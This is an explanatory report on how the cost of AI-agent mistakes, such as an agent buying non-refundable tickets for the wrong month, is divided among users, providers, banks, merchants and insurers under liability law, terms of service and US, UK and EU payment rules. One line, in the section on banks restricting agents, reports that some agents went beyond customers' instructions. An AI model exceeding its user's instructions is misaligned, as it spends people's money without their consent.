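# Who bears the residual risk when AI accidents are priced individually

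## How the cost of an AI accident is divided

An AI accident is a loss that an AI system causes without anyone intending harm, as when a self-driving car hits a cyclist or a program that manages someone's money sends it to the wrong place. Liability law determines whether a company must compensate the person who suffered the loss. Insurance may cover some of what the company does not pay, and that person bears the rest. Companies and insurers can price individually, using personal data to predict how risky each customer is and setting that customer's premium or contract terms to match. This may leave poorer people with more of the cost.

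Suppose a user who earns $40,000 a year gives an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, access to their email and bank account. The user asks for flights to a family wedding, but the agent misreads the date and buys $3,000 of non-refundable tickets for the wrong month. Some agents can already spend money. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay with a user's card. The user must approve each purchase for now, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the company expects people eventually to set spending limits and leave the buying to the agent.

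### Who might pay

The user could first seek compensation from the developer, which trained the underlying model, or from the business that deployed the agent, perhaps a travel site that built its booking service on that model. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect liability for such failures to fall mostly on developers and providers, though a user who should have known the system's limits and still used it dangerously may also be liable. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has prevented defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from answering a claim by blaming the system, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The user must still show that one of the companies is liable.

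*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed, with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could dispute the payment as unauthorised, arguing that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. The airline, as the merchant, might lose the money in that dispute or refund the tickets out of goodwill.

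Banks and card issuers also sometimes refund customers, but here they have reason to resist because they neither chose the tickets nor built the agent. Coyle (2026) explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that under UK law a payment usually binds the customer who authenticated it, even if an AI system filled the basket. Collins (2026) reported in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* that major US banks have told customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake. According to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments the agents authorise.

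An insurer pays only if someone in this chain holds a policy that covers the event. Part of the loss can also fall on a third party who neither used the agent nor signed a contract for it, such as a sister who was to travel on one of the tickets and forfeits her hotel deposit. The state pays if it runs a compensation fund, or if the loss pushes the user onto public benefits. The user bears whatever loss remains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagined an agent that loses $10,000 in a botched currency trade, asked who must repay it, and answered, "Right now, nobody has to." That overstates the law, because card protections and contract claims still exist, but it fairly describes what happens to a user who does not pursue them.

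### An identity for the cost

What the accident costs any one of these people follows from an accounting identity:

**cost borne by a person = loss + premiums paid + cost of claiming − compensation received − insurance payout**

The loss is the harm itself, valued in money. A premium is the price of an insurance policy, which the policyholder owes whether or not an accident happens. The cost of claiming includes legal fees, hours on the phone and unpaid time off work. Compensation comes from a party that is liable, or that settles to avoid a dispute, while an insurance payout comes from an insurer under a policy. Here are three ways the year could end for the user with the wrong tickets, with invented figures:

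| | User makes no claim | Travel site settles | User has insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Premiums paid | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| Cost of claiming | $0 | $200 | $100 |
| Compensation received | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Insurance payout | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| **Cost borne by the user** | **$3,000** | **$2,200** | **$660** |

The insured user's payout is $500 less than the loss because the policy has a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder must pay. Even a modest cost of claiming can make a right to compensation worth little when the loss is small. If the user had only a 15% chance of getting that $1,000 from the travel site, the claim would be worth $150 on average but cost $200 to bring, so a sensible person would drop it.

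The table describes a year in which the accident happens. Before the year begins, the relevant figure is the average cost over years with and without an accident. Suppose the chance of the accident is one in 50. An uninsured user who would make no claim faces an expected cost of $60 ($3,000 divided by 50). The insured user always pays $60 and has a one-in-50 chance of paying another $600 (the deductible plus the cost of claiming), for an expected cost of $72. Insurance costs this user $12 more on average but reduces the cost of a year with an accident from $3,000 to $660.

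Residual risk is the part of an expected accident loss that remains with a person after precautions, compensation and insurance payouts. It is $10, one fiftieth of the deductible, for the insured user and the full $60 for the uninsured user. Precautions reduce it by making accidents rarer or smaller, as when a user sets a low spending limit. Residual risk excludes premiums and claiming costs, which the person also bears, so a policy can reduce residual risk while raising the total the person bears.

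### What liability and insurance do

Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The user may have a case if the travel site never tested whether its agent reads dates correctly, but not if the site tested thoroughly and the agent misread a date anyway. Under strict liability, the company pays in both situations. The choice between the two rules therefore determines who bears the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. US products liability is strict in this sense, but according to Weil and colleagues, it applies only to products with a defect in their design, manufacture or accompanying information, and the injured person usually has to prove the defect.

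Neither rule covers lost money well. Weil and colleagues describe the general duty in negligence as a duty to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, but Coyle points out that it excludes pure economic loss, such as money lost through a payment error. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car is in a much stronger position than the user with the wrong tickets. Contract terms may also cap what the company owes. A company that loses in court may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it lacks the assets to pay, in which case the compensation term in the identity is zero.

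Insurance spreads the cost of accidents across a pool of users. If 1,000 users each pay a $60 premium into a fund and one in 50 has the accident, the fund takes in $60,000 and pays 20 claims of $2,500, or $50,000. The other $10,000 covers the insurer's costs and profit. An actuarially fair premium, which equals the expected payout, would be $50. This calculation works only if accidents happen to users more or less independently. Weil and colleagues warn that they may not, since many applications could run on the same few models and fail together. If one faulty update caused 200 of the 1,000 users to have the accident in the same year, the claims would come to $500,000.

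Policies also differ in whose loss they cover. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, and liability insurance pays when someone the policyholder has harmed makes a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for building an AI insurance market, argues that developers and the businesses that deploy agents need both. If the user with the wrong tickets had a first-party policy, it would pay without anyone having to prove fault, whereas the travel site's liability policy would help only if the site were liable.

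Two problems make insurers reluctant to offer everyone the same full cover at the same price. Moral hazard is the loss of incentive to take care once someone else carries the risk. For example, a fully insured user might stop checking what the agent buys. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, lists the standard remedies, including deductibles, monitoring and premiums set by individual risk. Adverse selection arises when people know more about their own risk than the insurer does. At a flat $60 premium, users who let agents trade currencies overnight will rush to buy, and those who only order groceries will stay away. The average claim then rises, and the premium has to rise with it. Individual pricing addresses both problems, but it can also split one pool into a cheap one and an expensive one.

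### Paying and bearing

*Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for how injury law should treat AI agents, separates the question of who pays, which it leaves to insurance, from the question of who is responsible, which it leaves to liability. Even together, the answers don't determine who ultimately bears the cost, because a company that pays compensation can recover the money through its prices.

If a company has a million subscribers and one in 50 loses $3,000 each year, a law requiring full repayment makes the company pay out $60 million a year, or $60 per subscriber. If the company then adds $5 a month to every subscription, the subscribers bear the cost. In the identity, that $60 counts as a premium, because each user has paid it in advance for a promise of compensation. The surcharge is regressive, since it takes 0.15% of a $40,000 income and 0.03% of a $200,000 one, but it also protects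 subscribers at either income from a $3,000 loss.

A company does not have to pass the whole cost of an accident on to its customers. If customers would readily leave, shareholders may have to absorb some of it. The company may also spend money on making accidents rarer, which lowers the cost for everyone. No one yet knows how this would work out for AI companies, so claims that users would pay all of the cost, or none of it, are doubtful.

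### Dollars, income and ruin

Bearing more of the cost of an AI accident can mean losing more dollars, losing a larger share of income, or being ruined by the loss, and the people who bear more can differ by measure. Better-off people may well lose more dollars for now, because they have more money for an agent to spend and are more likely to have an agent. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, opened only to subscribers on OpenAI's Pro plan. A $3,000 loss, however, is 7.5% of a $40,000 income and 1.5% of a $200,000 income.

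Whether an AI accident ruins someone depends on their savings. According to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), based on an October 2025 survey, half of US adults could not cover a $2,000 emergency expense from their current savings. Another 38% could cover $5,000 or more, and 12% fell in between. A $3,000 bill is therefore beyond the savings of between 50% and 62% of adults. Many would borrow or sell something to pay it. Among adults with family incomes below $25,000, only 21% had enough savings to cover three months of expenses, compared with 75% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. In the lower-income group, 34% had failed to pay some bill in full the month before, and an AI that buys the wrong tickets could cause them to miss rent.

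The same survey's figures on fraud show that the three meanings can lead to different conclusions. Among adults who lost money to fraud not involving a credit card, the median loss, before any recovery, was $400 for those with incomes below $50,000 and $600 for those with incomes of $100,000 or more. The richer victims typically lost more dollars, but the poorer victims typically lost a larger share of their income, since $400 is more than 0.8% of any income below $50,000 and $600 is at most 0.6% of an income in the top group. The income bands are too wide to show whether this also holds for the largest losses. Among all adults with incomes below $50,000, 61% could not have covered a $500 expense from savings.

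The Federal Reserve estimates that consumers recovered $44 billion of the $100 billion they lost to fraud in 2025. Users of AI agents might recover a smaller share of their losses. Fraud victims can often say that they didn't authorise the payment, which is harder for someone who gave the agent permission to spend.

No study appears to have measured how losses from AI accidents fall by income. Agents that spend money are too new to have left much of a record, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which tries to turn agents' behaviour into loss estimates that insurers could use, notes that even cyber insurance has had to work with sparse incident data. The best evidence comes from fields where insurers and courts have been dividing accident costs for much longer. Some car insurers monitor how each customer drives and price accordingly. Others set premiums partly by credit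 history, which is relevant to whether poorer people end up paying more. Several US states have limited what injured people can recover in court, so researchers can compare what happened before and after. The fit with AI is uneven because car insurers base their prices on decades of crash records, and nobody has comparable records for agents.

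## What terms of service leave with the user

Users must accept a provider's terms of service before using a chatbot or an agent. These terms usually contain liability waivers, by which the user gives up some or all of the right to compensation, and a liability cap, which sets the most the provider will pay. Both reduce the compensation term in the accounting identity before any accident happens. The practice is older than AI companies. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, reports such clauses at 287 of 352 platforms. An AI agent, however, can spend a user's money by mistake, which most of those platforms cannot do.

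### One contract, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January and apply to individual ChatGPT users, except those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, who have separate terms. If the user with the wrong tickets had given the job to ChatGPT instead of a travel site's agent, several clauses would make it harder to recover the $3,000.

OpenAI provides its services "as is" and disclaims all warranties. A warranty is a legally enforceable promise about quality, and the law sometimes implies one that the seller never made, such as a promise that the goods suit the buyer's purpose. Without a warranty, a misread date is not by itself a breach of contract. The user would need another legal basis, probably negligence, which makes financial losses hard to recover.

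Users also accept that they rely on outputs at their "sole risk" and agree to check them for accuracy before use. If the user had not checked the dates, OpenAI could argue that the user caused the loss or had agreed to bear it. The duty to check makes more sense for a chatbot's answer, which a person can read before acting on it, than for a purchase that an agent has already made. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which supplement the main contract, make users responsible for what "dots", the company's personal agents, do on their behalf, including transactions. Users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor the accounts involved. ConductAtlas dates these duties to an update of 30 September 2026.

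Another clause excludes indirect and consequential losses, which arise from the user's particular circumstances rather than the failure itself. A hotel room booked for the wedding weekend is a likely example. The tickets are harder to classify. If OpenAI agreed to buy the right tickets, the $3,000 spent on useless ones is arguably a direct loss. If it agreed only to provide access to software, the direct loss is the value of the subscription, and OpenAI owes nothing for the tickets because they are an indirect loss. The "as is" clause favours the second reading, and if a court agreed, the user's plan would make no difference.

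### A ceiling that rises with the subscription

If these exclusions don't rule out a loss, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A free user can recover at most $100. A user who pays $200 a month can recover at most $400 if the accident happens two months after subscribing, and $2,400 if it happens after a year. The limit applies to OpenAI's total liability, so two accidents in the same month would probably share one limit.

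Even if the tickets count as a direct loss and both users claim and win the maximum, the free user bears $2,900 of the $3,000 loss and the long-standing $200 subscriber bears $600. With a one-in-50 chance of the accident each year, the residual risk is at least $58 a year for the free user and $12 for the subscriber.

For anyone who pays more than $100 a year, the cap equals the past year's subscription fees. A free user can recover up to $100 despite paying nothing, but would recover a smaller share of a given loss than these subscribers. Even on the expensive plan, a subscriber whose agent wasted $30,000 would recover at most 8% of it.

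Whether the cap is harder on poorer people depends on who has which plan. A $200 monthly subscription takes 6% of a $40,000 income and 1.2% of a $200,000 income, so poorer users are probably more likely to have free or cheap plans, though confirming this would require data on subscribers' incomes. Free users may have less to lose for now because they cannot yet use ChatGPT Wallet. If free accounts gain such features and the cap stays as it is, the people with the lowest caps will face the same kinds of accident as everyone else.

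### Bringing a claim

A user with a dispute must first notify OpenAI and allow 60 days for an informal solution. After that, either side can start arbitration, in which a private arbitrator makes a binding decision in place of a judge or jury. A company called National Arbitration and Mediation runs the process, by video where possible. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal fees from the user unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous, which removes one of the main dangers of bringing a claim against a much richer opponent. Users can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of creating their account, but few people will be thinking about a lawsuit then.

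The terms also ban class actions, in which one claimant sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent overspend by $90 for each of 10,000 users. Their combined loss of $900,000 would be large enough to interest a lawyer. But if claiming costs each user $200 in fees and time, nobody has a reason to claim alone, and the users bear the whole loss. When small losses are spread over many people, the class action waiver can matter more than the $100 cap, because the cap doesn't affect losses below $100.

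OpenAI's terms let claimants share some costs. If 25 or more claimants with the same or similar lawyers file similar demands within 90 days, the arbitration company groups the demands into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. The 10,000 users would fill 200 batches. Each user would still have to file a demand, whereas a US class action for damages normally includes everyone affected who does not opt out.

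Individual claims in small claims court are exempt from both the arbitration requirement and the 60-day wait. These courts are cheap, and people usually appear without a lawyer. In California an individual can claim up to $12,500, well above the $3,000 for the tickets. But the exclusions and the cap still apply, so a free user could spend a morning in court to win $100 at most. A worker without paid leave would also lose that morning's wages.

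### Business customers and other providers

Organisations get somewhat better terms than consumers. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement for businesses, OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation. The agreement limits each side's liability to twelve months' fees, except in cases of gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or wilful misconduct. The consumer terms contain no such exceptions, so any would have to come from the law.

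OpenAI also gives businesses an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their legal costs and damages if someone claims that its services infringe intellectual property. For customers who build on its models or buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the indemnity also covers the models' outputs, unless, for example, the customer should have known that an output was infringing. It has no cap, but it would not help a business whose agent bought the wrong tickets. That business would do better than an individual mainly because it pays OpenAI more. A firm that spends $1 million a year has a $1 million ceiling, and it may have enough bargaining power to negotiate different terms. For shops that supply product listings to OpenAI, the *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* set a flat ceiling of $1,000.

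An individual who dislikes these terms will find similar ones elsewhere. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative (2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood in April 2026. It concluded that all four shift the risk of relying on the system to the user, and that paying for a subscription makes no material difference to this. The wording may be the same, but a cap that depends on fees gives different users different ceilings. The table shows the most that someone could recover after paying the same monthly fee for at least a year:

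| Monthly fee | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| $20 | $240 | $240 | $120 |
| $200 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $1,200 |

The fees are illustrative. xAI, which makes Grok, sets its limit at the fees paid or $100, whichever is greater.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) go further than OpenAI's by excluding direct losses as well as indirect ones, whether the user sues in contract, negligence or strict liability. Read literally, this leaves the user unable to recover any losses, and the liability cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce the exclusion. Anthropic adds that it would not offer the service without these limits, which raises the question, taken up later, of whether waivers keep prices down.

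Anthropic also requires individual users to indemnify it for claims that arise from their use of the service, including its reasonable legal fees. If a user's agent mistakenly deletes a stranger's files and the stranger sues Anthropic, the company could ask the user to pay. The user could then bear the stranger's loss as well as their own, and the terms do not cap the amount. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations. On the other hand, Anthropic's terms have no arbitration clause or class action waiver, so 10,000 users with the same complaint could sue together. They would have to sue in San Francisco, which is far for someone in Ohio with a $3,000 claim.

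Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Muse pays with a card generated for each purchase and asks the user before spending, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. ConductAtlas records that Meta's general terms offer its products "as is" and exclude indirect losses, though different terms may govern Muse. Meta also bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and within days rewrote its rules to make users responsible for their agents, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

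Providers could promise users more. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* draws on work by Diana Stern to set out three relationships between a provider and a user. A provider could be a fiduciary, which must put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. It could be a contractor, with duties that the two sides define. Or it could supply a tool and leave all the risk with the user. Greenwood (2026) observes in *Loyal Agent Evals* that commercial AI providers generally do not take on fiduciary duties in their consumer terms. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can still take on such duties in its own contract, so a travel site could promise to refund wrong tickets even though the model's developer does not.

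### A comparison of six services

The pattern is much the same in Europe. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) analyses the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of a consumer in the EU. The researchers worked from 21 documents archived on 6 November 2025 and wrote a codebook of 59 questions about the service, the user's inputs, the model's outputs and the applicable law. Four annotators worked in pairs, with a different pair for each service. Paired annotators gave different answers in 86 places, mostly because one had recorded something the other had missed or thought irrelevant. They then reviewed the text with a colleague experienced in legal terms until they agreed.

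None of the six providers promised any level of accuracy, performance or stability, and all reserved the right to change the service without notice. All six made users liable for inputs and outputs and accepted no liability for either. Paying customers received the same terms as free users.

Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot carry this responsibility, because the provider trains the model, adds its own hidden instructions to each request and decides what to filter. A user can only change the input and hope for a better result. Their argument is convincing for harms such as copyright infringement, which a user may be unable to detect in an output. It is less convincing for an agent with a spending limit, because setting a low limit is an easy precaution that only the user can take.

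The study's liability questions covered inputs and outputs that break the provider's rules or the law, not what a user recovers after an accident. The study also covers only written terms, and a provider may refund an angry customer regardless of its contract. It does show that a European consumer could not have found better terms by switching among these six services.

### Where waivers fail

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so third parties keep whatever rights ordinary law gives them. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car can sue the manufacturer whatever terms the passenger accepted, and a stranger whose files an agent deleted can sue the agent's maker whatever terms its user accepted. OpenAI's cap does not apply to the sister who forfeited her hotel deposit, but she would struggle to show that OpenAI had a duty to protect her money.

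Users who did agree to the terms can sometimes escape them too. US courts generally do not let a manufacturer use a contract to avoid strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer, though it is less clear whether software such as a chatbot counts as a product. California law, which governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms, also bars companies from contracting out of liability for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court confirmed that they cannot cap damages for wilful injury either. But an AI accident is by definition unintended, and courts often uphold waivers of liability for ordinary carelessness.

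Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California, both the way the parties made the contract and the term itself must be unfair. Take-it-or-leave-it terms that hardly anyone reads help meet the first requirement, but a court may still accept a low liability cap as a reasonable condition of a free service. Class action waivers are harder to challenge because the US Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule that treated many such waivers as unconscionable.

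The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would restrict waivers more directly. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and limit their use of contract terms to avoid that liability. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Consumers in the EU have stronger protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive also lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for death or injury. Pandit and colleagues matched several findings to this list, which also includes terms that limit a consumer's rights when a service performs inadequately, let the supplier change the service without a valid reason,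 or make the supplier the sole judge of whether the service conforms to the contract. They called most of these terms potentially unfair, since the list is only indicative and a court must consider each case. But they called DeepSeek's clause unfair because it applied only Chinese law to European users.

Even an unenforceable waiver can deter a user from making a claim if the user believes it is valid. OpenAI, like most of the providers in the study, limits its liability only as far as the law allows. Pandit and colleagues point out that ordinary consumers do not know where that limit is and have no lawyer to ask, so some will give up rights they still have. People who can afford legal advice are less likely to make this mistake.

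The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should change how much of the loss from physical harm falls on users. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software, whether or not the customer pays for it. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The company cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract. If a defective agent erased a family's photographs, a free user and a $200 subscriber would have the same right to compensation, with no cap tied to their fees. The directive also drops the old directive's €500 threshold, which excluded small claims for property damage.

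Software released before 9 December remains under the old rules unless a later update substantially modifies it, in which case it counts as a new product under the directive. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, but if a government is late, injured people generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, property used exclusively for professional purposes, or discrimination and breaches of privacy on their own. A self-employed driver could claim for an injury caused by faulty navigation software, but not for jobs lost because the software sent them to the wrong address. Even in Europe, the user with the wrong tickets would get nothing under the directive and would have to ask the airline, the bank or the card issuer for the money.

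## Who pays when an AI agent spends money wrongly

When an AI agent wastes $3,000 of a user's money, the user's rights under US law depend on how the agent paid. Debit cards, credit cards and wire transfers each have their own rules, all of which predate shopping agents.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit card purchases and most electronic transfers from a consumer's account. It protects people fairly well against theft. If someone steals a debit card and the owner tells the bank within two business days of finding out, the owner loses at most $50. If the owner takes longer, the limit is usually $500, but it doesn't apply to thefts that happen more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first one.

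These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. The definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a copy of the regulation, counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But it excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), official guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, counts debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer as access devices. Goodwin therefore concludes that the law presumes a payment is authorised if the user gave an agent credentials to make payments, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. On this reading, the user bears the $3,000 loss on tickets for the wrong month, despite never agreeing to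 buy them and being unable to use them.

The exclusion refers to a "person", and an AI agent isn't one, but this probably doesn't help the user. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the transfer. If the company running the agent is the person, the user gave that company the access device. The user has a better argument when the agent never holds any credentials and pays with a one-time code from the card network. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

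Banks have meanwhile written their position into their contracts. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms have treated an AI agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The clause applies to roughly 70 million digital customers. It extends a rule in the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which already made customers responsible for whatever their human delegates did, including transactions the customer did not want, unless the law prohibited this.

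Customers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so the new clause cannot make them pay for a transfer that Regulation E treats as unauthorised. The clause may still discourage some customers from complaining. California is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

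JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab have restricted outside AI agents since mid-October, according to Beliūnas's *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (2026). Axios reported that some agents had gone beyond customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Blocking an agent is an effective precaution because it keeps the agent from wasting the money in an account, but the customer also loses the use of the agent.

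### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is authorised if the person making the payment has actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is allowed to act for the cardholder. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the user with the wrong tickets would probably fail on this ground too.

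Regulation Z also lets a user who paid by credit card dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The user must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. If the user wins, the issuer normally recovers the money from the merchant through a chargeback.

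Whether this helps depends on whose agent made the mistake. If a travel site's agent agreed to book tickets for June and then sold the user tickets for July, the site did not deliver what it had agreed to. If the user's personal agent ordered July tickets from an airline, the airline delivered what the agent ordered. The user could argue that they never accepted the tickets, but the airline could reply that the user's agent accepted them on the user's behalf.

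Customers may win some of these weaker disputes anyway. Goodwin, which advises payment companies, warns that people who dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to present it as a failure of delivery, and that merchants bear the loss in practice. Large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to the company that runs the agent, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. Payment processors may also penalise or drop a merchant with too many chargebacks.

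Merchants can recover some of these losses by raising prices for all customers, whatever card they use. Suppose a travel agency with 10,000 customers loses ten disputes of $3,000 each in a year and raises its prices by $3 per customer to cover them. If half its customers use debit cards, they pay a cross-subsidy of $15,000 towards refunds that Regulation E would not give them.

PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks purchases when customers give an agent their card number, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payments company Stripe uses one-time virtual cards to complete agents' purchases, but merchants say these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

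### Wire transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form, governs wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if the customer never authorised it.

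An exception covers customers who can prove that whoever sent the order did not get access through them. A user who gave the agent a login cannot prove that. If the agent enters the wrong account number, the receiving bank can generally rely on the number unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. The user must then try to recover the $3,000 from whoever received it.

This table shows who would probably bear the $3,000 after three different failures:

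| What goes wrong | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card | Wire transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's agent orders the wrong dates | User | User, or merchant if the dispute succeeds | User |
| The agent orders correctly but the seller never delivers | User, unless the card network's rules help | Merchant | User |
| The agent pays after the user has told the bank to cut it off | Bank | Card issuer or merchant | Bank |

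In the second row, debit card users have more protection than Regulation E alone would give them, because Visa and Mastercard also let banks file chargebacks on debit cards, and many banks do so for undelivered goods. In the first and third rows, a user who notices the mistake quickly can also limit the loss. When customers book directly with a US airline at least a week before departure, the airline must let them either cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the fare for 24 hours without paying.

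### The UK and the EU

The user with the wrong tickets would have little more protection in Europe. The UK generally limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised payment to £35, and the EU to €50, but these limits rarely help a customer who authenticated the payment. UK banks must also refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, but that rule does not cover an agent's mistake where there was no fraud.

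For purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000, section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act makes the credit card issuer jointly liable with the seller for a breach of contract. This doesn't help a user whose agent ordered the wrong plane tickets, because an airline that supplies the tickets ordered has not breached the contract. In the UK and the EU, customers can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so a user whose agent ordered the wrong sofa might pay only for return delivery. This right does not cover passenger tickets. The US has no general equivalent for online purchases, though many American shops accept returns voluntarily.

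### What the card networks require

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance for agents' payments. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let agents pay to register with the network, authenticate each user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of every transaction. These duties should prevent some mistakes and make others easier to prove. A company that breaks them faces fines from the network, but the user gets no automatic refund. The user can still sue the company for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority, subject to the company's liability cap.

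ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, shows how such records could be used against a user. Approving a basket with a fingerprint or face scan creates a record of what the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that existing card protections continue to apply to eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. But a user who approved a basket showing July flights would have trouble claiming that they wanted June flights.

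The approval step is still worth having, because a careful user will notice the wrong month before paying. It protects users less if they approve purchases out of habit.

### American Express's promise

In April 2026, American Express went further than the law requires by pledging to protect cardholders from erroneous purchases by registered agents, as Kubinec (2026) reported in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, argued that agents will improve and that confident customers will make more purchases on the network. The early cost was likely to be small because agents had apparently made few purchases. Gebb joked that there had probably been as many press releases about such purchases as transactions.

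American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions for its Agent Purchase Protection, which covers only US credit cards that American Express itself issues. The agent must be registered, use the company's software, and send American Express the "purchase intent", a record of what the cardholder asked for and confirmed. If the purchase differs from that intent, the cardholder must first try to return it to the merchant where possible. American Express would then cover the full amount and other reasonable charges that the cardholder directly incurred because of the error.

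Suppose the recorded intent was two return flights arriving on 12 June, and the agent bought flights for 12 July. The claim should succeed and might also cover a change fee. If the user had asked for the "best" flights and got a ten-hour layover, American Express could refuse, because it may exclude requests that are subjective or impossible to verify. The outcome is less clear if the user asked for June but then approved a basket showing July, because the agent made no error if the approved basket counts as the purchase intent.

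The protection does not appear to have taken effect. On its page, American Express describes it as something for "the future", says full terms will follow, and reserves the right to change them at any time. In December the company extended ChatGPT Wallet, the first outside service to use its agent software, to cardholders on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan. In *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, Apetrei (2026) mentions only the protections that already come with the card.

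### Who pays with what

If poorer users rely more on debit cards, they get the weaker protection. In earlier rounds of the Federal Reserve's household survey, nearly all adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more had a credit card, compared with fewer than two-thirds of those with incomes below $25,000. More than a third of the lower-income group therefore could not use Regulation Z's dispute process. The Federal Reserve Banks' annual diary of consumer payments also shows that people with lower incomes make a larger share of their payments with cash and debit cards and a smaller share with credit cards.

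American Express's promise would probably widen this gap. The company issues some cards without an annual fee, but it is best known for expensive ones, and approval for any of them depends on the applicant's credit. Estimating how much the gap would widen would require data on its cardholders' incomes.

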